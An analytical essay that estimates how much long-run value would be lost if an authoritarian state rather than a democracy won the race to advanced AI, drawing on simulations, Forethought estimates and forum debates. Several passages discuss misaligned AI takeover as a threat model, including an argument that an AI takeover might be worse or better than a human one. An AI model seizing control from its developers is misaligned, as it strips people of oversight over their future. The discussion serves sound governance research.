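# How much long-run value would be lost if an authoritarian state rather than a democracy won the race to advanced AI?

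## What is being estimated, and on what scale?

Regime loss is the share of the future's expected value that would be lost if an authoritarian state, rather than a democracy, won control of the most advanced artificial intelligence and used it to decide how the long-run future goes. The subject draws on both AI governance and longtermism, the part of ethics that deals with effects on people who may live thousands or millions of years from now. Building AI quickly risks catastrophe, and people often defend taking that risk by arguing that a rival state would otherwise get there first. How much risk this argument can justify depends on how much worse the rival's victory would be, but people who make the argument seldom give a figure for that.

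### What there is to win

Several American companies say they want to build systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes President Donald Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and the White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) repeats his pledge that America will win the race.

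The slogan rests on a more exact idea, the *decisive strategic advantage*, which is a lead in power so large that no rival or group of rivals could resist it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to mean an advantage large enough for complete world domination. The military route to it starts with AI that speeds up AI research. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that if each generation of systems builds the next one faster, a lead of a few months could become the gap between roughly human-level and far superhuman systems. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists what the leader might then do, such as disabling an opponent's nuclear retaliation by cyberattack or building new weapons of mass destruction.

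A country might also become dominant without a fight, by outgrowing the others. Forethought argues in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that once machines can do all the work, a country can turn output into more labour, which produces more output, so large economies grow faster than small ones. A state or trading bloc that started with more than half of world output could pull away until it produced over 99% of it. But countries behind the frontier can imitate inventions that took the leader years to develop, and Forethought tentatively concludes that the leader would outgrow everyone else only if it made a large, coordinated effort to prevent this. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay disagreed, arguing that leaks and spying proceed at human speed and would not keep up with an economy innovating a hundred times faster than normal.

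Others doubt that anyone could win the race decisively. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that an AI strong enough to overwhelm rivals who have today's systems might not overwhelm rivals who are only slightly behind. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls it "not at all clear" that a decisive strategic advantage will be possible. Even Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper arguing that democracies must lead, warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line.

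Estimates of regime loss do not settle this dispute, because they are conditional on somebody winning. The *AI winner* is a state or coalition whose control of the most advanced AI lets it decide, alone or mostly alone, how the long-run future goes. Someone who thinks such a winner is unlikely can still compare an authoritarian winner with a democratic one, then discount the result for that low probability. But the condition limits what counts as evidence. Anthropic, for example, worries mainly about who will shape the rules and norms of a continuing contest. Much less is at stake there than the whole future, and a view about that contest does not carry over to the case where one side wins.

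### Regimes, peoples and leaders

"Democratic" and "authoritarian" are two ends of a range of institutions. V-Dem, a research project, uses the judgements of thousands of country experts to score each country from 0 to 1 on a Liberal Democracy Index, which combines free elections with checks on the executive, civil liberties and the rule of law. For 2025, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives Denmark 0.88, Taiwan 0.70, the United States 0.57 and China 0.04. It also sorts countries into liberal democracies, electoral democracies, electoral autocracies and closed autocracies, with China in the last group. The United States fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in a single year and went from a liberal democracy to an electoral one.

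Four of V-Dem's principal investigators, in a commentary printed with the report, call the cut-offs between categories arbitrary. The size of the American decline also depends on the index. Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy* compares V-Dem's drop of 0.18 on a one-point scale with a drop from 84 to 81 out of 100 at Freedom House and from 7.85 to 7.65 out of 10 at the Economist Intelligence Unit. All three indices show a decline, and on each of them the gap between the United States and Denmark is large enough to matter. Most discussion of an AI race is about the United States and China, so a figure for "democracy" drawn from that discussion describes a single democracy that is currently in decline.

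A regime is also different from the people who live under it and from whoever leads it. Anthropic says its concern is with the Chinese Communist Party, not the Chinese people. Taiwan shows that the distinction matters, because it shares much of the mainland's cultural inheritance but is a democracy. People can easily lose sight of this distinction when arguing. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, Tomás B. (2025) asked LessWrong's readers why artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be worse in the party's hands than in the US government's. One commenter defended America by citing the decency of its ordinary voters. Another replied that this compared the American people with the Chinese leadership, and that comparing the two countries' leaders produced no clear winner. The second commenter thought the best argument for America was that its president would be gone in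 under four years, which is a point about institutions. Regime loss depends on institutions, specifically on who can remove a leader, who can object, and whether they can still do so while the lasting decisions are being made.

### The formula and the scale

Write V_D for the expected value of the future given a democratic AI winner, and V_A for its expected value given an authoritarian one. Both assume that there has been no *misaligned AI takeover*, in which AI systems that do not share their developers' aims gain lasting control from humans. Regime loss is then

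L = 1 − V_A / V_D

L is 0 if the two futures are equally good and 1 if an authoritarian victory is as bad as having no future at all.

The values need a common scale, and *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) provides one in an essay co-written with Fin Moorhouse. Zero is extinction with no morally valuable successor to humanity, and 100% is the *best feasible future*, defined as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A *near-best* future has at least 90% of that value and a *mostly-great* future at least 50%. People with different ethics, such as a devout believer and a utilitarian, will have different best feasible futures in mind.

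Someone who values a future at 10% on this scale considers having it for certain exactly as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. The method works only for moral views that can provide a complete and consistent ranking of prospects, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some reasonable views cannot.

The same method gives L directly, without reference to the best feasible future. It compares a guaranteed authoritarian victory with a gamble between democratic victory and extinction. If the two are equally good when the chance of democratic victory is 70%, then V_A/V_D is 0.7 and L is 30%.

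### Half of what, exactly?

Suppose V_D is 10% of the value of the best feasible future and V_A is 5%. An authoritarian victory would then halve the value of the future, a loss equal to 5% of the value of the best feasible future. The inputs below are invented and only illustrate how these two measures differ.

| V_D | V_A | Regime loss (L) | Points of the best feasible future lost |
|---|---|---|---|
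| 80% | 75% | 6.25% | 5 |
| 10% | 5% | 50% | 5 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 50% | 0.5 |
| 10% | −5% | 150% | 15 |

Which measure to use depends on the decision. Someone weighing an authoritarian victory against extra risk of extinction needs L, because extinction would destroy all of V_D, so the size of V_D cancels out. Someone choosing between helping a democracy win and making the democratic future better needs the loss in percentage points. If V_D is 10%, raising it to 20% gains more than the five-point gap between the regimes in the table's second row. Five points is still a large loss, since MacAskill calculates that removing a 20% risk of extinction gains only 2 points if the future after survival is worth 10%.

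V_D could plausibly be low. MacAskill expects a surviving civilisation to reach less than a tenth of the best feasible future, partly because value may behave like a product of many factors, so that a single failure greatly reduces the total. In a toy model with five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the expected product is only about 0.03. If an authoritarian winner halved the expected score on one factor and left the other four unchanged, the expected product would fall to about 0.016. L would be 50%, however many other factors there were. L can therefore be large even when the difference in points is very small.

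According to a comment in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a future worth a tiny percentage of the best one need not be barren or hollow. It might be our own world with all the harm and pain removed.

V_D and V_A are averages, so L can be large even when the typical outcome is the same under both winners. If a democratic winner had a one in ten chance of reaching the best feasible future, an authoritarian winner had a one in twenty chance, and either would otherwise achieve almost nothing by comparison, L would again be about 50%. Much of the disagreement over L could therefore be about the chances of rare, excellent futures and hardly at all about what ordinary life would be like.

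### Futures worse than nothing

The scale extends below zero because a future with enough suffering is worse than extinction. If V_A is negative, L rises above 100%. For example, if V_D is 10% and V_A is −5%, L is 150%, so the loss is one and a half times the value a democratic winner would have delivered. How easily a future's value becomes negative depends on the weight one gives to suffering. MacAskill reports a personal estimate, from draft work, that bads such as suffering deserve roughly four to ten times the weight of goods such as happiness. At a weight of ten, one unit of suffering cancels ten units of happiness.

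L can also be negative, if the authoritarian future is better. The formula fails when V_D is zero or negative. For example, if V_D is −5% and V_A is −10%, L is −100%, which wrongly suggests that an authoritarian victory would be a gain. People who expect even a democratic future to contain more bad than good should use the difference in points instead.

### Linear and bounded views of value

Two people who agree on what each regime would do can still disagree about L if they disagree about how value grows with resources. On a *linear* view, twice the resources, well used, are twice as good. MacAskill and Moorhouse count about 20 billion galaxies within reach, so on this view an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future. On a *bounded* view, each additional resource adds less value as the total approaches a ceiling,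 and a civilisation could come close to that ceiling with a small part of the resources available.

Suppose, for illustration, that a democratic winner would put 80% of all resources to good use and an authoritarian winner 20%, with the rest lying idle. On a linear view, L is 75%. On a bounded view where each additional tenth of the resources halves the remaining distance to the ceiling, the authoritarian future reaches 75% of the ceiling and the democratic one 99.6%, so L is about 25%.

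The regime can matter as much on a bounded view as on a linear one. If the ceiling applies to the value of the entire universe, and the universe holds a great deal of life elsewhere, humanity's contribution covers so little of the curve that the view is practically linear. Bounded views can also be very sensitive to cruelty. MacAskill and Moorhouse examine a version that totals goods and bads separately and applies the ceiling to the goods. If a happy civilisation around a single star is already enough for a mostly-great future, then a civilisation spread over 10²² stars can fall short of mostly-great because one part in 10²² of it is bad. On that version, a regime that kept up even a minute amount of persecution could lose most of the value of its future. Linear views also have an awkward consequence, because they rate a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction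 above the certainty of a wonderful civilisation confined to our solar system.

### Takeover and war are separate questions

People who prefer a democratic winner often have safety in mind as much as values. In several of the most popular replies to the LessWrong discussion that Tomás B. started, commenters argued that Chinese development would be more secretive, that fewer institutions could check a reckless project, and that China has a smaller AI safety community. They said little about what either government would do with a superintelligence it could control. One commenter cited a 2024 survey that found nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier safety. Anthropic likewise reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. This evidence is relevant to the chance that a winner loses control of its AI, but not to L, which assumes the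 winner keeps control.

Mixing the two causes double counting. Suppose, for illustration, that V_D and V_A are both 10%, but that the chance of a takeover is 20% if a democracy leads and 30% if an authoritarian state leads. Treat a takeover as worth zero. A democratic lead is then worth 8% and an authoritarian lead 7%, a shortfall of one eighth, even though L is 0. Someone who reports that eighth as the loss from authoritarian rule, and then adds a separate allowance for takeover risk, counts the same risk twice.

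War also needs its own entry, because the danger comes from the race itself, whichever side is ahead, and arises before anyone has won. *Demonstrating Restraint* describes how a government that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage may fear for its country's survival, and might accept a risk of nuclear escalation to prevent the rival from gaining it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that racing would encourage states to automate nuclear decisions.

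The separation is not perfect, because how a state wins can change the value of its victory. MacAskill observes that a world that narrowly escapes catastrophe is more likely than others to be uncoordinated and poorly directed afterwards. By the same reasoning, a democracy that won after a nuclear exchange, or by suspending checks on its power to move faster, would probably have a lower V_D than one that won with years to spare.

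## What numbers have been put forward, and how were they reached?

Almost nobody has published a figure for regime loss. The long replies to Tomás B. on LessWrong compare the two governments mostly in words. In June 2026 another LessWrong post, *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, returned to the question, and its author had not even seen a survey of which country people would prefer to win. The available numbers come from one simulation, one rough calculation and scattered forum comments. None of these sources reports L, but it can be calculated from several of them.

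### A simulation and a rough calculation

The most direct estimate comes from a Monte Carlo model that a pseudonymous author published in 2024 on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. Such a model draws each uncertain quantity at random many thousands of times and averages the results. The author assigned a value of 0 to extinction and 1 to a future in which an international consortium builds transformative AI without time pressure. On that scale, an American victory in a race is worth 0.95 on average and a Chinese victory 0.8. The model handles the risk of catastrophe separately, so these numbers can be used as V_D and V_A, and L is then 1 − 0.8/0.95, or about 16%.

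The author put a normal distribution around each average, with a standard deviation of 0.25 for the American value and 0.5 for the Chinese one. On these assumptions, about 5% of Chinese-led futures are worse than extinction, compared with almost none of the American-led ones. If one future of each kind is drawn independently, the Chinese-led one is better about 39% of the time. The author admitted to having no clever way of choosing the shape of the distributions. One character in the post, which is written as a dialogue, thinks lognormal distributions would be far better. A lognormal distribution has no negative values, so using it would rule out futures worse than extinction.

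The author estimates a high value for a Chinese victory for several reasons. The author thinks most of the future's value depends on settling the universe after a long period of moral reflection, and expects nearly every government to do badly at that. The author also sees a 35% chance of American decision-makers ignoring the public and taking power for themselves. Finally, the effect of who wins may fade over time, much as a visitor to Europe today might not notice if Carthage had beaten Rome.

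The 16% could be too low even on the author's own inputs. The author defines catastrophe as an event that destroys humanity's future potential, and puts its probability at 20% for China and 10% for America, citing less attention to AI alignment in China. But a permanent dictatorship could also meet that definition, and any part of the extra 10 points that represents dictatorship belongs in L. If all 10 points represented dictatorship, L would be about 25%.

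A second calculation implies a larger loss. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* compares how good the future would be, given no AI takeover, if AI research became fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. Its two estimators, Mia and Will, assumed that nearly all expected value lies in near-best futures, then calculated the chance of reaching one by multiplying the probabilities of several conditions. The world must avoid both control of almost everything by fewer than 20 people and other catastrophes such as war and engineered pandemics. Enough people with good enough values must hold power, and their moral reflection and their bargains with others must not go wrong. Mia put the chance at 21%, 27% and 14% for the three dates, and Will put it at 4.4%, 6.8% and 4.3%. Both estimates fall between 2035 and 2045, mainly because authoritarian governments such as China's would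 have more influence by then.

The calculation has no separate total for each winner, but it does give separate risks of extreme power concentration: 50% for China and 10–20% for the United States, depending on the year. If nothing else differed, a near-best future would be 56–63% as likely after a Chinese victory as after an American one, and L would be about 38–44%. Other inputs would probably raise L. A shortage of well-motivated people in power, for example, is treated as much more likely after a Chinese victory. The effect on moral reflection could go either way, because better ideas may win out in an open society, but state control of information might protect people from AI-made ideologies that corrupt their values.

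The gap between 16% and roughly 40% comes largely from what each method counts as valuable. Ordinary decent lives count in the simulation, and its author thought daily life in China was not that bad. The calculation counts only near-best futures, so a contented but unambitious civilisation scores the same as an extinct one. The higher figure is therefore unsuitable for anyone who thinks such a civilisation would already achieve most of what is worth having.

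Mia's percentages are three to five times Will's, but the two agree fairly well on ratios. Mia rates the 2035 future 1.29 times as good as the 2027 one, and Will rates it 1.54 times as good. This agreement is mildly encouraging for an estimate of L, which is also a ratio. But the two were colleagues filling in the same model, and Forethought warns that repeating the exercise on another day could easily change which date comes out best. Several inputs are labelled "illegible guesses" in the working.

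### Dividing the harm of a Chinese victory

People sometimes find it easier to say how much of their worry is about the far future than to put a value on the loss. In the LessWrong thread *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win the AI race?*, where "x risk" means existential risk, one commenter attributed perhaps two fifths of the harm to a higher risk of AI takeover and the other three fifths to a worse far future if no takeover happens. When asked whether "takeover" included the Chinese Communist Party using AI to seize control, the commenter said it meant only takeover by misaligned AI, so the three fifths corresponds to regime loss as defined here.

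The split does not give L by itself, but it does once somebody supplies the takeover risks. Let T_D and T_A be the chances of a misaligned AI takeover when a democracy and an authoritarian state win, and treat a takeover as worth nothing. The expected value lost through an authoritarian win is

(1 − T_D)V_D − (1 − T_A)V_A = (T_A − T_D)V_D + (1 − T_A)(V_D − V_A)

On the right, the first term is the cost of the added takeover risk and the second is the cost of a worse future. If they stand in the ratio two to three, the second is 1.5 times the first, and dividing by V_D gives

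L = 1.5 × (T_A − T_D) / (1 − T_A)

The commenter gave no takeover risks, so the inputs below are illustrative.

| Added takeover risk (T_A − T_D) | Takeover risk if the authoritarian state wins (T_A) | Implied L |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 20% | 4% |
| 10 points | 20% | 19% |
| 10 points | 40% | 25% |
| 20 points | 40% | 50% |
| 20 points | 70% | 100% |

The same split is compatible with almost any L. Someone who accepts the split and thinks the winner's identity hardly affects takeover risk must also think it hardly affects the far future. If they instead expect a takeover in most cases and think a Chinese win would make one considerably more likely, they must regard Chinese-led futures that avoid takeover as nearly worthless.

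The result also depends on how the formula counts the harm from an authoritarian win, which both raises the risk of a takeover and makes a future without one less valuable. The equation above measures the loss from the added takeover risk using the value of a democratic future. Using the value of an authoritarian future is equally legitimate and lowers the 25% in the third row to about 18%. If a takeover would still leave a fifth of the value of a democratic future, the original method gives 20% instead of 25%.

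The commenter also argued that China is more likely to win if the race is close, and that a close race probably increases takeover risk whoever wins. Some of the two fifths may therefore result from racing rather than from Chinese leadership. Anyone using the formula has to use the commenter's definition of added risk, which the commenter did not specify.

The EA Forum simulation has both kinds of input, so it allows a comparison. Its figures imply that 44% of the harm of a Chinese win comes from added catastrophe risk and 56% from a worse future, which is close to two fifths and three fifths. With the simulation's risks of 10% and 20%, the commenter's split would give an L of 19%, compared with the simulation's own 16%. Agreement between two people is weak evidence, especially when they write for overlapping communities, but it suggests that people can hold similar views on the split and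 still differ widely on L because they disagree about takeover.

### Judgements without numbers

Many writers have expressed a view on the size of the loss without giving a figure. The fullest discussion is *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, an EA Forum post whose author takes a broadly utilitarian view. The author tentatively expects people under a victorious Communist Party to have fairly high welfare, but expects their future to miss most of the value it could have had. This puts V_A below half of the best feasible future. L can't be calculated from this, because the author makes no matching judgement about an American-led future. If V_D were 10%, for example, V_A could be 9%, making L 10%, or 1%, making L 90%.

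Some people think the loss is close to zero. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* treats the amount of power Xi Jinping, Mark Zuckerberg and Joe Biden have today as very important, but expresses uncertainty about how much it would matter after a singularity, the point at which AI changes the world beyond prediction. On this view, the Chinese government put Uyghurs in camps because it feared revolt, and a ruler nobody could overthrow would have no such reason. One of Tomás B.'s commenters argued that differences between political systems become negligible compared with a superintelligence.

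Other views imply a negative L. A commenter on the EA Forum post was torn but might slightly prefer a future dominated by the Communist Party. In the discussion that Tomás B. started, one participant thought China was more likely than America to share out the wealth that AI creates, and rated fair distribution at least 100 times as important as American-style free speech. At the opposite extreme, another participant feared that Chinese rulers might use a superintelligence to kill everyone who is not Han Chinese.

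The answer can also depend on when the race ends. A commenter on *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* accepted that an obedient Chinese superintelligence might be no worse than a nationalised American one under the current administration, but expected the next administration to be better. On this view, L could be about zero if the race ended in 2026 and clearly positive if it ended in 2030, even if China stayed the same.

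### A ceiling on the value of a democratic future

If MacAskill is right that surviving futures average less than 10% of the value of the best feasible future, that limits how many percentage points an authoritarian win could lose. His average covers both democratic and authoritarian wins. Suppose, for illustration, that democracies win 80% of the time and that authoritarian futures are worth nothing. Then 0.8 × V_D is less than 10%, so V_D is less than 12.5%. The loss is therefore under 12.5 percentage points, even though L is 100% by assumption.

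If authoritarian futures have positive value, democratic ones must be worth less for the average to stay at 10%. With an L of 25%, V_D is at most 10.5% and the loss is at most 2.6 points. The ceiling rises only if authoritarian futures are worse than extinction. If V_A were −10%, for example, V_D could reach 15%, and the loss would be 25 points.

Even 12.5% may be too high. MacAskill defines survival as avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, so an authoritarian future worth nothing would arguably not count as survival. Excluding it from the average would put V_D below 10%. His average also includes worlds in which no single state wins. If those worlds tend to go better than worlds with one dominant state, a democratic winner's future must be worth even less.

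Given the ceiling, someone who shares MacAskill's pessimism cannot consistently believe that a democratic victory would secure most of the future's potential value, though none of this limits L.

### Aliens, machines and dictators

A few people have put numbers on other possible rulers of the future. In an EA Forum exchange about ceding the universe to AI, one commenter estimated that control by aliens would be worth 50–90% as much as human control, and control by AIs that had taken over 10–30% as much. The commenter saw no strong reason to prefer humans to aliens, since both would be in much the same position, except that the aliens might be sadistic or lack empathy. But the commenter thought an AI takeover would be strong evidence that the developers had failed to give the AI the values they intended.

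The other participant found this bizarre and saw no reason for AI to be stranger than actual aliens, since people train it on human writing and will try hard to align it. This participant gave aligned AI 100% if built tomorrow and 50% if built in 100 years, and gave unaligned AI 15% and 25%. The figure for aligned AI fell with delay because the participant was attached to people now alive and to their communities and values, much of which will be gone in a century. The two participants gave similar figures for unaligned AI, 10–30% and 15%, but disagreed about what makes a future good. Similar estimates of L could hide the same kind of disagreement.

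The figure for aliens does not necessarily cap L at 50%. Even if a randomly chosen alien civilisation would achieve at least half of what humans would, an authoritarian state could achieve less than that if its rulers are a worse sample of humanity than aliens are of intelligent life. The commenter's reasoning about AI allows for this, because it gives great weight to how the ruler came to power.

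Tom Davidson, who studies how small groups could use AI to seize power, argued in 2025 that a takeover by humans might be worse than one by AI, because people fall well short of their own moral standards, whereas current AI models are mostly patient, honest and unselfish. The main reply is that these models are a poor guide to an AI that has taken over, since the takeover itself would suggest that its training had failed. Davidson recognised that this counts more heavily against AI than against humans. The commenter put the value of an AI-run future at 10–30% of that of one under human control. If a dictator's future were only that good, L would be around 70–90%. That range combines two people's views, and neither of them proposed it. It also concerns an individual or small group seizing power rather than an established party-state winning a race.

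Other estimates address how likely lasting totalitarianism is. The economist Bryan Caplan put a 5% probability on a world totalitarian government emerging within the next thousand years and lasting at least a thousand. Two people could accept that figure and still disagree completely about how much value such a government would destroy. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice*, counts an unrecoverable dystopia as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction. That classification depends on the assumption that most of the future's value would be lost, but an estimate of L has to establish how much would be lost.

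### Do these judgements deserve a number?

There are ordinary reasons to distrust these estimates. The commenter who estimated the value of alien and AI control had spent about one day on the subject, and guessed that the people worth deferring to had together spent less than three years of full-time work on it. In *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win the AI race?*, a participant reported hearing the same people give takeover risk as their central worry about China in one setting and Chinese values in another. If people choose whichever reason they expect to persuade the listener, asking them to divide the harm between the two may not reveal what they believe. Attachment to their own country may also distort their answers.

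An essay posted on the EA Forum in June 2025 raised a deeper objection, arguing that judgements about the whole long-run future often warrant no precise number, however carefully people make them. A phrase such as "China wins" covers an enormous range of possible worlds, many of them shaped by forces nobody has thought of. Putting a value on it means averaging over all those worlds, and people have no sound way to weight them.

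The essay gives two grounds for trusting an intuition. People may understand the mechanism, as when they judge that a sandwich will not kill them, or they may have a record of success with similar problems. They have neither when judging a civilisation run with superintelligence. The existing record is discouraging, since well-meaning people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the distant future might have tried to spread Christianity by force. The essay also uses the AI race as an example. Helping America win seemed valuable to many people concerned with AI risk, until some of them became less certain that an American project would be much better than a Chinese one.

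The essay's alternative is an interval. If the plausible values for one option run from well below those of the other to well above, the two options are incomparable rather than equal. If they were equal, any small improvement to one would make it the better choice, but incomparable options remain incomparable after a small improvement. Applied to L, this would mean that a person could have no view on whether an authoritarian victory would be worse, and that learning of one more modest advantage of democracy should not give them one.

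One reply is that skilled forecasters make quick numerical judgements about wars and elections without tracing every causal path, and still do better than chance. But those events depend on familiar human behaviour, and superforecasters' estimates of AI risk have remained orders of magnitude apart after long debate. In the comments below the essay, a critic objected that the argument leads to absurd conclusions. The author agreed that torturing one's family and giving $100 to an animal charity are incomparable if judged only by impartial effects on welfare across all time, but added that other moral principles still forbid the torture. Many readers will take this incomparability as a reason to reject the theory.

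The best reply here is narrower. The essay is about the total effect of an action on everything that will ever happen, whereas L compares two futures after specifying who wins and ruling out a misaligned takeover. Much of what nobody can foresee, such as how many other civilisations exist or what physics allows, would affect both futures, and some of it cancels out of the ratio. That leaves the effect of institutions, which people know something about. Small differences between institutions might still grow in unpredictable ways, so a point estimate is not justified, but a range is reasonable and can be enough. For example, someone who puts L between 5% and 60% can reject any policy that makes sense only if L is above 80%.

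By that standard, the 16% from the simulation, the roughly 40% from the power-concentration figures and the 25% from the split are explicit statements of someone's assumptions rather than measurements. Averaging them would not produce a measurement either.

### What a proper survey would ask

A better estimate would require telling respondents which government wins, in what year, under which leader, and by how wide a margin, and that the winner's AI follows instructions. Without those details, one person will picture the present American administration and another its successor, and their answers will differ for reasons unrelated to democracy.

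The survey should ask for the two takeover risks first, so that respondents can record that worry separately. It can then use the gamble between democratic victory and extinction from the previous section. Together, these answers imply how a respondent should divide the harm between takeover and a worse future. Also asking for that division directly would show whether the respondent's views are consistent. Anyone who would choose extinction over a guaranteed authoritarian victory needs a further question, because their V_A is negative and no gamble of this kind can have an equal value.

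Averages alone would lose much of the information. The simulation's author thought a Chinese victory would be worse on average but gave it a substantial chance of turning out better, so respondents should state that chance too. They should say whether their view of value is linear or bounded, and how heavily they weigh suffering against happiness. They could also estimate Forethought's factors separately for each winner, rather than for each date, as the original exercise did. They should be free to give a range, or to say that they have no number.

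The design would need some checks. Half the respondents could see the countries' names and the other half only a description of their institutions, to show how much the names affect the answers. Including people from outside both countries would also help reduce bias for or against either one. Asking everyone again a month later would show how much their answers change.

A large online poll would be a risky place to start. A researcher commenting on *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be* described a survey that asked people in several countries what share of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever. In the unfiltered data, a quarter of Chinese respondents appeared to answer 58% or more. That threshold fell to 10% after the researchers removed people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers. Questions about how much value would be lost if an authoritarian state won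 are just as abstract and require more arithmetic, so a small panel with time to argue and revise would probably be more informative.

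## How good would lives be under a secure authoritarian regime?

OscarD's 2025 post *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be* tentatively predicts fairly high average welfare (how well lives go for those who live them) under a victorious Chinese Communist Party. It relies on the argument, mentioned in the previous section, that a ruler nobody could overthrow would have less reason to repress people. If the prediction is right, a large L has to come from something other than miserable lives.

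### Would a secure regime repress less?

The party now polices speech closely because a protest can grow into a threat. If the party had a superintelligence, everybody would know that revolt was hopeless. OscarD imagines miniature drones that incapacitate anyone attempting serious violence. With such drones, the state would no longer need to stop dangerous ideas from spreading, and it might forbid little besides violent rebellion.

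OscarD also gives the persecution of minorities little weight in the long run. The party might assimilate minorities by force, or exclude them when it settles space and creates digital minds, so nearly everyone in its future would be culturally Han Chinese. The persecution of this century would then be tragic but small compared with trillions of later lives. This reasoning applies only if persecution ends, and a regime could find new groups to mistreat, including majorities. For example, digital minds could far outnumber humans if they do most of the work, and the regime could mistreat them if they can feel.

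The post includes two objections to its own prediction. Authoritarian regimes have rarely relaxed control even when firmly entrenched, and free speech may add little to a life if it cannot change anything. OscarD still tentatively expects somewhat more personal freedom than China allows today.

History is weaker evidence here than it looks, because every past regime faced threats to its rule. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus, Harris et al., 2026) describes North Korea, where the regime has lasted since 1948 even though nearly half the people are malnourished, and still runs political prison camps. But its rulers have powerful foreign enemies and a much richer rival state across the border, so we can't infer from their behaviour how they would rule if they were secure.

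A bigger problem for OscarD's argument is that regimes can be cruel for reasons other than fear. Althaus and colleagues observe that the Nazi camps, Stalin's Gulag and the Khmer Rouge's Tuol Sleng prison often inflicted more suffering than deterrence, interrogation or social control seemed to require. They infer that some of those responsible thought their victims deserved to suffer. Making a regime secure would not change that belief.

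Repression in the Soviet Union and China eased considerably after Stalin and Mao died. MacAskill points out in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that advanced technology might let a leader live indefinitely, or train an AI to imitate his personality and put copies of it throughout the government and army. A secure regime might therefore never have the change of leader after which earlier dictatorships softened.

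### Planning without famine

Centrally planned economies have innovated less than market economies, and their mistakes have sometimes been catastrophic. The worst was the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign of forced collectivisation and industrialisation, which led to a famine that killed tens of millions of people. OscarD thinks superintelligence could for the first time let a central planner process information about as well as a market does. Such an economy might still waste a lot, but it would probably avoid mistakes on the scale of the Great Leap Forward.

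Better calculation would have solved only part of the problem in 1959. Local officials were inflating their harvest reports, and Mao purged his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, for criticising the policy. An AI with its own sensors could bypass dishonest officials, but it would not help much if the leader punished it for bad news too, or had it trained to agree with him. Still, a planner with superintelligence would probably have so much to distribute that nobody would go hungry even if a lot was wasted.

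Whether people would receive their share is a separate question. One commenter on OscarD's post argued that the party is still nominally communist, and so more likely than American AI companies to spread the benefits evenly, but conceded that it might keep them for itself. The commenter also noted that China ranked first in a 2023 Ipsos happiness survey, though only in the middle of the World Happiness Report. These rankings are some evidence that people can live contentedly under the party today, but they are less useful for predicting life under a government that no longer needs its people's labour or consent.

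### Contentment by design

MacAskill thinks the population of a dictatorship with advanced AI would more probably support the regime than resent it and be held down by police, as usually happens in fiction. He expects this because the rulers would have designed people to support them. Most new beings would probably be AIs, whose makers can choose their preferences, and it may become possible to choose the preferences of biological children too. Rulers who were certain that nobody would rebel would not need to watch or control anyone.

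This seems to strengthen the case for high welfare, since the regime wouldn't need even OscarD's drones. But a person can support a government and still have a bad life, as a devoted soldier can be in constant pain. Designers could make workers loyal without giving them any pleasure, and loyal workers might never complain, so the absence of police would be poor evidence that anyone was doing well.

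If the designers also make people happy, that happiness counts in full on the view that welfare consists of pleasant experience, whatever its source. It also counts on the view that welfare consists of getting what one wants, unless that view excludes wants that others planted for their own purposes. A third view holds that a good life also needs things like knowledge, friendship and control over one's own choices. On that view these lives are partly good, because the friendships may be real even though people lack control over their own choices.

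Parents and schools shape everyone's preferences, so it is not enough to object that somebody else chose these people's. The more serious difference is that the regime would have designed its citizens so that they could never reject their preferences, as many people now reject their upbringing. Asking them whether they mind would not resolve the problem, because the designers could have made them approve of that too.

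Any discount for designed contentment applies to both regimes, since parents and companies in a democracy might also create beings who cannot question the values they were given. Suppose, for illustration, that both futures have the same number of beings, all equally happy, but 90% of those in the authoritarian future cannot question their values, compared with 30% in the democratic one. If the happiness of such beings counts in full, L is 0. If it counts for half, V_A/V_D is 0.55/0.85 and L is about 35%. If it counts for nothing, L is about 86%. People who agree on all the facts about these two futures could therefore still disagree about L, because they value this kind of happiness differently.

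### The same lives on different views of value

People who agree about how well lives would go can still disagree about how much total value those lives would have. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any one time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Most people would think this future achieves a large share of the best possible value, and that judgment is the main attraction of a bounded view, on which value has an upper limit.

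One way to capture that intuition is to add up everyone's wellbeing and pass the total through a function that flattens out:

V = f(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here w₁ to wₙ are the individuals' wellbeing levels, and f always increases but never exceeds an upper limit. Forethought gives the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, as an example.

Suppose that both futures contain the same number of people, but lives under the authoritarian winner are on average three quarters as good. If total wellbeing, measured in units of one common-sense utopia, is four in the democratic future and three in the authoritarian one, then with f = tanh the democratic future reaches 99.9% of the ceiling and the authoritarian one 99.5%. L is about 0.4%, even though the average life in the authoritarian future is a quarter worse.

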